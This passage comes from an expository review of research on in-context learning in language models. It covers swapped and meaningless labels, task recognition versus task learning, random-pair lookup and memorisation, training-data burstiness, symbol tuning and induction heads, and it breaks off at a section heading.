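Scores in the RANDOM setting barely changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with about 350 million weights, beat chance by around 10 points with eight demonstrations. Scores in the ABSTRACT setting mostly started below those in the RANDOM setting but rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model and Meta's open model OPT-66B did about as well with meaningless labels as with correct ones. ABSTRACT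 scores rose more steeply for sentiment than for harder tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

These curves explain much of the disagreement with Min and colleagues, who mostly used models with at most 13 billion weights and 16 demonstrations. Pan and colleagues also found little difference between correct and random labels in small models with few demonstrations. The gap widened in larger models because only correct labels became more useful.

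Both studies tested the largest GPT-3 model. It could match its normal accuracy with meaningless labels, but it never followed swapped labels more often than chance. The tasks and prompts differed, but the most likely reason for the gap is that the two tests measure different things. When the labels are "0" and "1", the mapping in the prompt has little to compete with, whereas a swapped mapping has to outweigh everything the model learned about the words "positive" and "negative". A model that fails with swapped labels may still have learned the mapping, but its training may have had more influence on its answers.

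Pan and colleagues cautioned that a model might handle abstract labels by relating the patterns in the prompt to concepts from its training, which would be a more advanced form of task recognition. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) defines task recognition more narrowly, as identifying the set of possible labels, and task learning as choosing the right one. The paper reports that the two involve largely different attention heads, which are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text.

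### Competition during training

If a model has both abilities, they may develop together, or one may improve as the other declines. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tested checkpoints from the training of open models in Pan and colleagues' three settings. They counted two successive checkpoints as a case of competition if accuracy rose by more than a point in either the RANDOM or the ABSTRACT setting and fell by more than a point in the other. They defined the intensity of the competition as the drop divided by the rise. If recognition rose by 4 points while learning dropped by 2, for example, the intensity would be 0.5.

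All eight models in their main comparison showed some competition, and in some it occurred more than half the time. Models with more intense competition tended to end up worse at ordinary few-shot tasks, with a correlation of −0.59. In the Pythia family, which uses the same training set-up for models of different sizes, competition began earlier in larger models but was generally less intense. Wang and colleagues suggested that larger models have the capacity to keep the two abilities separate.

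Movement in opposite directions is weak evidence that one ability suppresses the other, because two unrelated scores that each rose and fell at random would also do this half the time. Large fluctuations are also common. Wen and colleagues saw OLMo3 models switch repeatedly during training between following swapped labels and ignoring them. The checkpoint that was best at recognition was usually not the one that was best at learning. When Wang and colleagues combined the predictions of two such checkpoints, the two small models together outperformed a single model with more than twice their total number of weights.

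### Replications with newer models

Min and colleagues' result has not held up well on newer models, even small ones. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, repeated the experiment on 16 of the original datasets with seven models of about a billion weights each, some of which were not transformers. Scores on these tasks, which included judging sentiment and detecting hate speech, varied significantly with the share of correct labels. When at most a quarter of the labels were correct, adding demonstrations made the models worse. Because the models were small, size can't explain why the results differ from the original ones. Newer training data and methods might, but the experiment didn't isolate their effects.

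The pattern is clearer in models that take images as well as text. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tested Qwen3-VL models on questions about simple computer-drawn shapes. They shuffled the labels of 32 demonstrations and compared the scores with those for no demonstrations. The model with 235 billion weights fell from 81.1% without demonstrations to 57.5% with shuffled labels, while the one with 2 billion barely moved, from 63.7% to 63.4%. The large drop is more informative than the small one, because a model that ignored the pairing of shapes and labels would not have got worse when the labels were shuffled. The larger model must therefore have been using the pairs.

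The same researchers also found a case in which a model needs to recognize the task. They edited photographs so that, for instance, a peacock had three legs, and asked models how many legs were visible. The models often answered "2", the usual number for a bird. Over five tasks of this kind, 16 demonstrations raised the largest model's accuracy by 27.2 points on edited images but only 2.9 points on unedited ones. The demonstrations probably made it clear that the task was to look at the picture, rather than teaching the model to count legs. Without them, it might have relied on general knowledge about animals.

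Swapped labels remain difficult for many open models, at least with short prompts. Krishna Kumar tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, using up to eight demonstrations. With eight demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy against the true labels was 79.3% when the demonstration labels were correct and 52.8% when they were swapped. On one set of film reviews, it followed the swapped labels 52.6% of the time, which is about chance. Krishna Kumar also reported a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every case, but this measure counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one. No answer can match two different labels, so the rate would be zero for any model. The accuracy figures do show that the swapped demonstrations cancelled the model's usual preference for the true labels without reversing it.

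Wang, Tse and Zhu reached a more optimistic conclusion. All their small models did better with swapped-label demonstrations than with no demonstrations. But the answers were scored against the swapped labels, so a model that is good at the ordinary task starts well below chance. Its score could rise a lot just because the demonstrations made its answers more random. Only a score above chance would show that it had adopted the swapped mapping.

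With more demonstrations, swapped and meaningless labels can work as well as ordinary ones. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of online advertising for illegal goods and services, tested a Mistral model with 7 billion weights on labeling texts "benign" or "illicit". It reports that swapped and meaningless labels did badly with fewer than 16 demonstrations, but with 32 or more they matched the ordinary labels and sometimes did slightly better. When the model had to sort the texts into many categories, such as "porn" or "gambling", demonstrations with meaningless labels gave better results than no demonstrations but never matched those with ordinary labels.

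Agarwal and colleagues extended swapped-label tests to hundreds of demonstrations in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024). According to Krishna Kumar, smaller models still struggled with that many demonstrations. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) repeats the swapped-label test on financial news with three possible labels. The model learned to use the swapped labels, but it needed substantially more demonstrations to do so than to adopt a persona.

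Set side by side, the results with swapped labels don't reduce to model size:

| Source | Model | Demonstrations | Result with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | GPT-3, largest version | 16 per class | About chance |
| Wei and colleagues | text-davinci-002 | 16 per class | Followed the prompt on about 77% of queries |
| Wei and colleagues | Flan-PaLM, up to 540 billion weights | 16 per class | Never followed the prompt more often than chance |
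| Krishna Kumar | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | Followed the prompt on 52.6% of film reviews |
| *Seeing the Unseen* | Mistral, 7 billion weights | 32 or more | About as accurate as with ordinary labels |

An instruction-tuned model with 7 billion weights succeeded where one with 540 billion had failed, given a similar number of demonstrations. But the models came from different years and were tested on different tasks. It may be easier to override what a model has learned about "benign" and "illicit" in advertisements than about "positive" and "negative" in reviews.

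### What a new query leaves in place

All these experiments with swapped or meaningless labels test the model on a new input, so it normally has to recognise the input's class from what it learned in training before it can use the mapping in the prompt. The mapping itself can contain very little information. With two classes and two known symbols, there are two possible assignments, or one bit. With four classes there are 24, or about 4.6 bits. The list of 20 random pairs with 1,000 possible outputs contained 199 bits. A model could therefore do very well with meaningless labels and still be poor at retaining a long arbitrary mapping. The weaker results of *Seeing the Unseen* with many categories are consistent with this, although telling the categories apart is also harder.

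If the prompt contains texts similar to a new query, a model can answer the query without knowing its class. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models sort political texts into categories using written definitions. They then attached each definition to the wrong label, so "march" might have the definition of a rally. Without demonstrations, models rarely followed the new definitions. On American news reports of protests, Mistral-7B used the label's original meaning 55.8% of the time and the new definition 10.8%.

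Demonstrations changed the results greatly. For each query, Mishra and colleagues found the most similar texts in the training set and used 8 to 20 of them as demonstrations. When these texts kept their old labels, Mistral-7B scored between 0.021 and 0.025 against the new definitions, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers relabelled the same texts to match the new definitions, it scored between 0.485 and 0.704. This looks like strong evidence of task learning, because only the demonstrations' labels changed.

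But the demonstrations were texts that resembled the query, and often most of them shared its category. On two of the datasets with their original labels, a program that gave the most common label among the demonstrations, without using a language model, achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that demonstrations brought. Mistral-7B may have been doing something similar with the relabelled texts, in which case it was taking labels from the prompt without necessarily working out what any of the categories meant.

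### A new task or known tasks combined

Li and colleagues investigated whether a model that can use meaningless labels has learned a new task or combined tasks learned in training. They compared three hypotheses, which were that models select a task from training, that they learn new tasks with a general learning procedure, and that they combine known tasks into new ones. They used Meta's LLaMA2 models, mostly the 70-billion-parameter version, on datasets of product reviews, film reviews and news.

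Li and colleagues first replaced each label with a random token. The 70-billion-parameter model scored near chance with few demonstrations but above 80% with more, and on two of the three datasets it eventually matched its score with ordinary labels. Even the 7-billion-parameter version scored well above chance with 32 demonstrations. Since a task such as labelling good reviews with a random token almost certainly never occurred in training, Li and colleagues rejected the idea that the model simply selects a task it learned in training.

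Li and colleagues then left the labels alone and replaced every token in the reviews and the surrounding text with another token, using the same replacements throughout. The model scored near or below chance, however many demonstrations it got. A simple statistical classifier using only token counts, trained on the same scrambled demonstrations, scored around 50%, compared with 41% for guessing. They argued that a general learning procedure should handle altered prompts as easily as altered responses, because the underlying task is the same, and took the model's failure as evidence against such a procedure.

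Altered prompts are harder to undo than altered responses, though. With altered responses, a model only has to learn a handful of new labels, each of which appears many times, while the cipher in altered prompts covers every word of a new review, including words that may appear once or not at all in the demonstrations. The simple classifier also did poorly on the altered prompts. Fang and colleagues, however, who replaced only some of the tokens in their ciphers, measured a small gain from consistent replacement. So the LLaMA2 experiment is evidence against the idea that the model learns from a prompt as well as a standard algorithm would, but it doesn't show that the model can't learn any mapping from a prompt.

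For the third hypothesis, Li and colleagues split the altered-response task into two steps. The model judges a review as "positive" or "negative", which it can already do, and then converts that word into the random token. They tested the second step alone, with prompts that paired the label words themselves with tokens. The query's pair always appeared in the prompt, so this was a repeated-pair test. They also tried replacements that had something to do with the original words. These are the scores with 32 demonstrations:

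| Replacement for each label word | Reviews | News topics | DBpedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random token | 93.2% | 93.8% | 59.8% |
| Antonym | 97.0% | 99.9% | 84.5% |
| Synonym | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Related keyword | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.3% |

DBpedia, which sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, was the hardest task. It had the most pairs to keep apart, but each pair also appeared only two or three times in the 32 demonstrations, compared with about 16 times in a task with two pairs. It is unclear from the scores which difference mattered more. A linear model trained on the same random pairs recovered 99.9% of them. LLaMA2 thus made errors on a task that needed no generalisation, though it made fewer when the words in a pair were already related.

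Random replacements that were easier to look up on their own also tended to give better results in the full task with reviews or news. The correlation was between 0.34 and 0.42 over 500 random mappings for each dataset. This modest correlation fits the idea that the model performs two steps, but some of it could come from certain tokens being easier to produce in any task.

Li and colleagues went further and suggested that even an arbitrary-looking conversion might be a chain of known tasks. By repeatedly taking synonyms, they got from "positive" to "tang" and from "negative" to "or", and LLaMA2 still scored above 90% with these pairs. But with enough steps, almost any word leads to almost any other. If every such chain counts as a combination of known tasks, the hypothesis is nearly impossible to disprove. A simpler explanation is that the model could already judge the review and picked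 up the pairing of "positive" with "tang" from the prompt.

Familiar labels can interfere even with that second step. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) describes a test in which the demonstrations included the query itself, paired with either its dataset label or a random one. Models could answer correctly in both cases by copying the label, but they copied random labels less reliably. This gap tended to be larger in more capable model families.

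## Whether random pairing rules out memorisation

If a tester picks "Gabel" at random as the output for "cat", the model won't have learned that pair from a dictionary in its training text. But training may still play a part in a right answer. In the lookup test by Li and colleagues, LLaMA2 did better with synonyms than with random replacements, even though the prompt contained every pair it needed.

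Random pairing prevents a model from relying on pairs it memorised in training, such as "dog" and "Hund". The model can still use what it learned in training about each token separately, such as how common "Gabel" is and which words tend to appear near it. It can also still use a learned procedure for looking up pairs.

### Stored pairs

Random pairing removes the advantage of having stored a pair, but it doesn't guarantee that the pair is new to the model, since any two tokens may have appeared side by side in training by accident. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs. If GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens had covered them evenly, each pair would have occurred about 120 times. In real text, some pairs occur constantly and a great many never do. These accidental pairings don't help the model on average, because the tester draws the outputs without regard to the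 training text. With longer strings, accidental matches become practically impossible, because a list of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word sequences and no training text could hold more than a tiny fraction of them.

Storing random pairs in weights also takes a lot of training. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, trained a small transformer, with about 701,000 weights, to add pairs of seven-digit binary numbers. There are 16,384 such sums, and the model trained on 12,288 of them. It learned to add in fewer than 50 epochs (passes through the training set) and did almost as well on the sums it hadn't seen. As a control, Maltoni and Ferrara kept the inputs but replaced every answer with eight random binary digits. After 1,000 epochs, the model got 87.8% of the training answers right, and its accuracy on the other inputs had not improved.

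The random answers totalled only 98,304 bits, or about a seventh of a bit per weight, so limited capacity was probably not the main obstacle. Maltoni and Ferrara attribute the difficulty to very similar inputs having completely different outputs, which left the model with no regularity to exploit.

*Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* reports a similar difficulty with a larger model, GPT-2 Small, and 40,000 pairs of random eight-character strings. A model that had stored every pair perfectly would have a loss of zero. With each output used only once, GPT-2 still had a loss of 3.60 nats after 20 epochs. As an average per token, this means it typically gave the right token a probability of about 2.7%. Pretraining on ordinary text lowered the loss only to 3.03. Twenty epochs is short compared with Maltoni and Ferrara's thousand, and a simpler network without attention reached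 0.48 in 50 epochs. The GPT-2 losses therefore reflect how slowly it stored the pairs, not how many it could eventually hold.

### Random tokens in a prompt

A pair may appear only once in a prompt. Niu and colleagues tested how well models perform in this case, using four tasks made of random tokens. They ran 1,000 examples per task on ten Pythia models (14 million to 12 billion parameters) and four Llama models (1 to 8 billion). Except when studying rare tokens, they used common whole words from the Brown corpus, a standard collection of English text.

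In the simplest task, copying, the prompt contains a random sequence and the token that follows it, then some unrelated tokens, then the same sequence again. In one example, "Category 40 ids node struction Yolk yes Category 40 ids node", the right continuation is "struction". This is in effect a repeated-pair test with a single pair, whose input is four tokens long. A harder version inserts different random tokens into the two occurrences of the sequence, so only part of it repeats.

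The other two tasks require more than repetition. In Word Index, each demonstration is a random sequence followed by the token from one fixed position, as in "Tim crane yes -> crane", and the query is a new sequence. In Word Content, a token hidden among distractors determines the label. Niu and colleagues also tested translation and a puzzle about two countries swapping capitals, but excluded both when investigating memorisation because they require stored facts.

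These are some of the results for the largest Pythia model and for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | Setting | Pythia-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Ten-token sequence | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Copying | One-token sequence | 82.2% | 92.0% |
| Copying with insertions | Ten-token sequence, ten inserted tokens | 70.7% | 93.7% |
| Word Index | Second of four tokens | 22.4% | 40.0% |
| Word Index | Last of four tokens | 90.1% | 99.1% |
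| Word Content | Two labels, no distractors | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Word Content | Two labels, ten distractors | 66.9% | 71.8% |

In the main copying tests, with sequences of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, every Pythia model with at least 410 million weights was right at least 93% of the time. The model with 160 million weights was right 45% to 60% of the time, and the three smaller ones at most 7.2%.

The version with a one-token sequence is the closest to "owl → Treppe", and there the larger Pythia models scored only between 38% and 83%, probably because one repeated token is weak evidence that the text is about to repeat. In ordinary prose, the second "the" in a paragraph usually comes before a different noun from the first. Results from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B support this explanation. It scored between 31% and 63% with one-token sequences, depending on how many unrelated tokens came in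 between, but at least 93.9% with two-token sequences. The model could evidently copy, but a single repeated token often wasn't enough to make it do so. The arrows and line breaks in a typical list of pairs might provide the missing cue.

Some of the other scores are less impressive once guessing is taken into account. In Word Index, picking one of the four tokens at random would score 25%, so Pythia-12B's 22.4% for the second position is no evidence that it had learned the rule. In Word Content, a model that knew the two labels and guessed between them would score 50%. Pythia-12B's score there fell from 99.4% to 66.9%, which is a fall from about 99% to 34% after correcting for guessing.

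### Common tokens and rare ones

Niu and colleagues then looked at whether copying depends on how common the tokens are. Counting every token in a modern training set would be extremely expensive, and Llama's developers haven't disclosed theirs. So the researchers estimated how common each token was from its index number in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers usually build a tokenizer by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most common adjacent pair into a new token. Tokens that formed early have low numbers and tend to be more common. The estimate is rough, partly because developers often build the tokenizer from different text than they use to train the model.

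For this experiment, Niu and colleagues used ten-token sequences and took all the tokens in a prompt from one band of 1,000 index numbers, such as 10,000 to 11,000. Accuracy tended to fall as the index numbers rose, with a correlation of −0.70 for the Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion weights and −0.76 for the one with 12 billion. For the Llama models, the correlation ranged from −0.63 to −0.94 over the first 100,000 tokens. Their accuracy then dropped sharply where Llama's vocabulary switches to 28,000 extra tokens, which are rare and come from languages other than English.

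A correlation measures how regularly accuracy falls, but not how far. A model whose accuracy fell in even steps from 99% to 97% would have a correlation of −1. The Pythia models with at least 410 million weights also did better on the common English words (98.6% to 99.9%) than on any of the index bands. But the bands include word fragments as well as whole words, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of a token's frequency from any effect of its form.

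The link with frequency was strongest early in training. Pythia models began to copy at around step 1,000 of 143,000, starting with common tokens, and the correlation then had a strength of about 0.95. By step 20,000 it had weakened to about 0.7, where it stayed. The gap between common and rare tokens was also about the same size in models from 410 million to 12 billion weights. Niu and colleagues concluded that neither more training nor larger models would close this gap. These results are good evidence for the Pythia family, but the largest model tested is small by current standards, and the conclusion also covers far larger ones.

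### Whether the procedure ignores its symbols

From these results, Niu and colleagues argued against the view that in-context learning is only recall of training text, and against the view that it is a symbolic algorithm that works the same way whatever the tokens are. They attribute the second view to Olsson and colleagues, who studied induction heads in 2022. These are attention heads that copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Olsson and colleagues held that if token A was followed by token B earlier in a text, models can predict B after a later A "regardless of what A and B are".

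The case against pure recall is strong. A model can't have stored random sequences that it never saw, and accuracy close to 100% is unlikely to be luck. But this is only evidence against recall of the sequences themselves. The models plainly learned the skill of copying in training, since the early checkpoints couldn't do it.

The case against a symbolic algorithm is weaker. Niu and colleagues show that accuracy depends on the tokens, which refutes the claim that models copy equally well whatever A and B are. But a general procedure can make mistakes when its inputs are poor. A transformer represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers stored in the weights. Training adjusts the embeddings of rare tokens less often, so the model may have trouble telling two rare tokens apart, and matching will then fail even if the matching procedure is completely general. The copying procedure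 may also work correctly, but a rare output may start with such a low probability that the model still predicts a more common token. Because Niu and colleagues took each prompt's tokens from a single frequency band, their results can't distinguish these explanations. Pairing common inputs with rare outputs, and rare inputs with common outputs, would help distinguish them.

The same reply applies to the effect of distractors. This effect shows that the models don't carry out an error-free search, but a noisy version of a general procedure would also get worse as the number of candidates increased.

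Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, took a more direct approach. They studied MultiBERTs, transformers that learn by filling in missing words, and replaced some embeddings with random numbers to create tokens the models had learned nothing about. They put two of these tokens into sentences of the form "The … is …" and tested whether a small classifier, trained to read the part of speech from one of the middle layers, could still tell the noun from the adjective. A person can do this with "the gluck is wug" because the positions of the words are enough.

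Accuracy on the invented tokens rose early in training, then fell to chance by the end. Pythia-1.4B showed a similar rise and fall. For real words, the models came to rely more on what they had stored about each word and less on its position. Given a sentence such as "The happy is dog", they increasingly treated "happy" as an adjective.

These results support Niu and colleagues' view that ordinary training produces a procedure tied to familiar tokens, but they also suggest that this isn't a built-in limit of transformers. Anand and colleagues trained small models on an artificial version of the task and repeatedly reset the embeddings during training. The models could then handle tokens they had never encountered. When they reset the embeddings for only part of the training, a model could learn to use its weights for common tokens and the context for rare ones. However, telling nouns from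 adjectives differs from looking up pairs, and a rare token in Llama is still more familiar to the model than a list of random numbers.

### Competition from the rest of the vocabulary

A model learns not only how frequent each token is but also which tokens usually follow it, so a new pair such as "cat" and "Gabel" has to compete with the other tokens the model predicts after "cat". *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (Kolling, Vo and Toneva, 2025) calls this competition vocabulary interference. It comes from associations stored in the weights, not from other pairs in the prompt.

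Kolling and colleagues gave six open models, with 1 to 9 billion weights, a prompt that repeated a single pair of tokens (x y x y x …) and ended with the first token. The models learned to give the second token with 90% to 100% accuracy, though they needed different numbers of repetitions. Llama2-7B's accuracy began to fall after about 40 repetitions, and Mistral-7B's after about 3,000. The researchers could not fully explain the decline.

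The researchers mainly studied how the models represent the two tokens internally. At its last layer, a model represents each position in the text as a vector, a long list of numbers, and cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The researchers compared the similarity of x and y when the pair first appeared with their similarity after many repetitions. To estimate vocabulary interference, they sampled 1,000 tokens, placed each one after x, and measured how similar its representation was to that of y in the same position. The interference score is the median of these similarities. A high score means that the model represents y after x much as it represents many other possible continuations.

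Pairs that were initially very different became more alike with repetition, but less so when interference was high. Moderately similar pairs became less alike, and more so with higher interference. Pairs that were already very similar stayed roughly as similar when interference was low and became less alike when it was moderate or high. Kolling and colleagues suggest that the model has to separate the new pair from its many competitors to predict it reliably.

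So even when a model picks up a pair entirely from the prompt, what it learned in training affects how it represents that pair. The experiment measures changes in representations, and the models' accuracy was high overall, so it doesn't show that high interference causes wrong answers. It's also an easy form of the test, because with only one pair in the prompt, a model can succeed by continuing the alternation, without choosing between several outputs.

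### How training produces the lookup procedure

Nobody programs a language model to look up pairs, so something about its training must encourage this. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause in the training data. They trained small transformers on sequences of images of handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight images, each followed by a numerical label, and then a ninth image for the model to label. The images came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets.

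In most of the experiments, a character kept the same label throughout training. A model could therefore learn the labels in its weights, or copy the label from the sequence if the query's character had already appeared there. To test in-context learning, Chan and colleagues showed the model four examples each of two characters it had never seen, then asked about one of them. They assigned the labels 0 and 1 to the two characters at random for each sequence. To test in-weights learning, they asked about a character from training that wasn't among the eight examples in the sequence.

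Several properties of the training data made the models more likely to use the context. One was burstiness, the tendency of an item to appear in clusters. In a bursty sequence, the query's character appeared three times among the eight images, as did one other character, to stop the model from simply choosing the most common label. Training on more bursty sequences made the model better at in-context learning and worse at in-weights learning. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each of them rarer, had the same effect. Giving each character several possible labels, with one label used consistently within a sequence, also helped, as did varying the drawings of each character.

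These properties all make it harder for the model to rely on its weights. If a character is rare, the model gets few chances to store its label, and if the label changes between sequences, the model can find the right one only in the current sequence. Natural language has similar properties. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gives the word "burstiness" as an example, since it appears several times in that paper and not at all in most others. The paper summarises this line of research as showing that, without such properties, in-context learning takes much more training to appear or never appears.

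At first, no model could do both kinds of learning well. The exception came when some characters were much more common than others, following Zipf's law:

frequency ∝ 1 / rank^α

With α = 0, all characters are equally common. With α = 1, the second most common character appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Word frequencies in many languages roughly follow this pattern. Models trained with α = 1 memorised the labels of the ten most common characters and could also learn new characters from the context. The models never memorised the labels of the rarer characters at any value of α. The design of the network also mattered. Older recurrent networks with the same number of weights never got above chance on the in-context test, whatever settings Chan and colleagues tried.

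Chan and colleagues presented their results as evidence against the idea that language models only draw on examples from training. They are right about the pairs themselves, since both the characters and the assignment of labels were new. But the models had practised the procedure on a huge number of sequences with the same layout, and the labels 0 and 1 were familiar. So the models still depended on training, though in a different way from a model that remembers "Hund".

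### People trained on the same kind of data

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, adapted this design for human participants. A screen showed seven images and seven digits in a ring, with a query image in the middle. During training, the query also appeared in the ring, and the right digit was always three steps clockwise from it. Participants were not told this rule, but they could discover it from feedback after each trial, or memorise which digit went with which image.

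The final test used new images, so that only the rule could help, or familiar images missing from the ring, so that only memory could. Four groups of 30 people trained with different values of α. These are the average scores for the two extreme groups, with chance at about 10%:

| Training data | New images (rule needed) | Familiar images (memory needed) |
|---|---|---|
| All images equally common (α = 0) | 85.7% | 7.3% |
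| A few images very common (α = 4) | 17.0% | 97.4% |

Small transformers also scored close to either 100% or chance. By the end of training, nearly all the groups of people and transformers did well on the training trials, so those scores couldn't be used to tell which strategy a learner had adopted. A few transformers instead picked one of the seven digits in the ring at random, which raised their odds of being right from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 7. The equivalent in a list of pairs is guessing from the answer set.

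When half the trials were varied and half were repetitive, 31 of 50 transformers and 17 of 50 people learned both strategies. People who saw the varied trials first were better at using the rule than people who saw the repetitive ones first, and they remembered the familiar images no worse. Transformers lost their first strategy as they learned the second, in either order.

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's results suggest that a learner that relies on training may still be learning from the context. The people who could apply the rule to new images also needed the right kind of practice, and those who trained mostly on a few images rarely learned the rule.

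### Practice on the format

If training can teach a model to look up pairs, developers can also train a model specifically for such tests. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, did something close to this with Google's Flan-PaLM models. They took 22 ordinary classification datasets, removed the instructions, and replaced the labels with arbitrary words, numbers and strings of letters. The new labels came from a set of about 30,000 and changed from prompt to prompt, so the demonstrations were a model's only way to work out what a label meant. The extra training was short, at 1,000 steps for the largest model and 4,000 for the others.

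They then tested the models on 11 new datasets, using labels that had not appeared in the tuning. The average scores with meaningless labels and no instructions are below. Guessing would score 42.4%.

| Model | Before symbol tuning | After symbol tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM, 8 billion weights | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| Flan-PaLM, 62 billion weights | 50.5% | 60.3% |
| Flan-PaLM, 540 billion weights | 58.1% | 63.6% |

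After tuning, the model with 62 billion weights did better than the untuned one with 540 billion. Tuning also helped on problems of a kind absent from the tuning data, such as removing the last item from a list. On these, the smallest model improved by 18.2 points and the largest by 3.6. With swapped labels, scores rose by 26.5 to 34 points, but only to about chance on average, because instruction tuning had left the models so far below it.

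With ordinary labels and instructions, the smallest model's score fell from 63.9% to 57.6% after the tuning, while the larger models improved slightly. Wei and colleagues suspected that the tuning had overridden some of the small model's prior knowledge.

This kind of practice may weaken a test with arbitrary pairs, depending on what the tester wants to find out. A model that retrieves 95 of 100 new random pairs has taken them from the prompt, with or without practice.

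Practice matters if the tester wants to know what training on ordinary text can produce, and it can also distort comparisons. If one model has practised on lists of pairs and another hasn't, the difference in their scores may be a poor guide to how well either would learn from a less familiar kind of prompt. The gains on list problems suggest that some of the benefit is general, but those problems also used the familiar layout of a few solved examples followed by a query.

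Low scores are harder to interpret for the same reason. Before symbol tuning, the smallest Flan-PaLM model scored less than two points above guessing on prompts with meaningless labels and no instructions. Four thousand steps of tuning raised its score by 8.6 points, so inexperience with such prompts caused at least part of the failure, which a tester might have blamed entirely on the model's size.

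## How a model finds the output paired with an input

A model can learn a procedure for looking up pairs from ordinary training, and training on the format can improve that procedure. For a short list of single-token pairs, two layers of attention are enough, and the procedure fits in a small table. It is harder to establish what large language models do with real prompts. Researchers have to alter the signals inside a model and see how its answer changes.

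### Exact lookup in two layers

The following prompt has four pairs and a query. It has no arrows, so each output comes straight after its input ("Wolke" means cloud):

```
cat Gabel owl Treppe nettle Honig kettle Wolke owl
```

Suppose that each word is a single token. The right continuation is "Treppe".

A transformer processes this text in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output at every position as its input. An attention head compares a vector from the current position with a vector called a key from each position up to that point. The softmax function turns the comparison scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then uses these weights to average another set of vectors, called values, from the same positions.

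Fu and colleagues sketch how two such layers can find the answer. In the first layer, each position attends to the one just before it and copies its token. The position also keeps its own token, so it now holds both:

| Position | Own token | Token before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | none |
| 2 | Gabel | cat |
| 3 | owl | Gabel |
| 4 | Treppe | owl |
| 5 | nettle | Treppe |
| 6 | Honig | nettle |
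| 7 | kettle | Honig |
| 8 | Wolke | kettle |
| 9 | owl | Wolke |

In the second layer, the head compares the token at position 9, "owl", with the entries in the last column. Only the entry for position 4 matches, so the head attends to position 4 and copies the token there, "Treppe".

The first layer is necessary because attention only carries information from earlier positions to later ones. Position 3 holds "owl", but it can't receive information about "Treppe", which comes later. Position 4 can receive and store the information that "owl" came before it.

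Softmax never gives any position a share of exactly zero, so some of the other tokens always leak into the copy. If the matching position scores 5 and the other eight score 0, the match receives this share of the attention:

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 8) ≈ 0.95

With 200 pairs and the same scores, there would be 400 other positions and the share would fall to 0.27. To keep the share from falling as the list grows, the gap between the matching position's score and the other scores has to grow too.

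The procedure only requires the model to recognise two copies of a token as the same, whatever the token means. Real models do this less reliably when the token is rare. Fu and colleagues also trained a two-layer attention model on short lists like this one, and it scored 100% on new lists. So two layers are enough in practice, though training may have found a different solution from the one in the sketch.

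The simplest version fails when the prompt puts an arrow between each input and its output, as many tests do, so even a small change in layout can require different heads. The prompt now ends in "owl →", so the current token is an arrow. Four earlier arrows match it, and a different output follows each one. A head that matched only the current token would spread its attention over all four outputs, which is no better than guessing among them. One more head in the first layer would fix this by copying the token from two places back. The position of "Treppe" would then also hold "owl", and a later head could match it to the word just before the final arrow.

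### Induction heads

Fu and colleagues based their sketch on a mechanism that Anthropic researchers had found in trained models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two attention heads in different layers that work together. A previous-token head copies each token into the position after it. An induction head uses that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and makes that token more likely to come next. One-layer models don't have this mechanism, but the researchers could work it out in detail in two-layer attention-only models.

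Large models are too complicated for the same analysis, so Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads in them by behaviour. They gave a model the same sequence of random tokens twice and looked for heads that attended to whatever had followed the current token the first time. Random tokens are useful because a head can't score well by picking a plausible continuation.

They then followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as the difference between how well a model predicted the 50th token of a text and how well it predicted the 500th. This measure improved abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed in the same period. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted with them. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Sahin, Feucht and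 colleagues, 2026) points out that many people cite this timing as evidence that induction heads underlie in-context learning in general.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads do most in-context learning. They suggested that these heads can also do approximate matching, in which the model finds something similar to the current token and produces something similar to what followed it. A head could then help translate a sentence by finding the matching word in the other language. They rated their evidence for the proposal as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational for large ones. Their measure of in-context learning is also very broad. A model might predict the 500th token better because the earlier text reveals the topic or the author's style, and using either doesn't require looking up a pair.

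### Labels as memory slots

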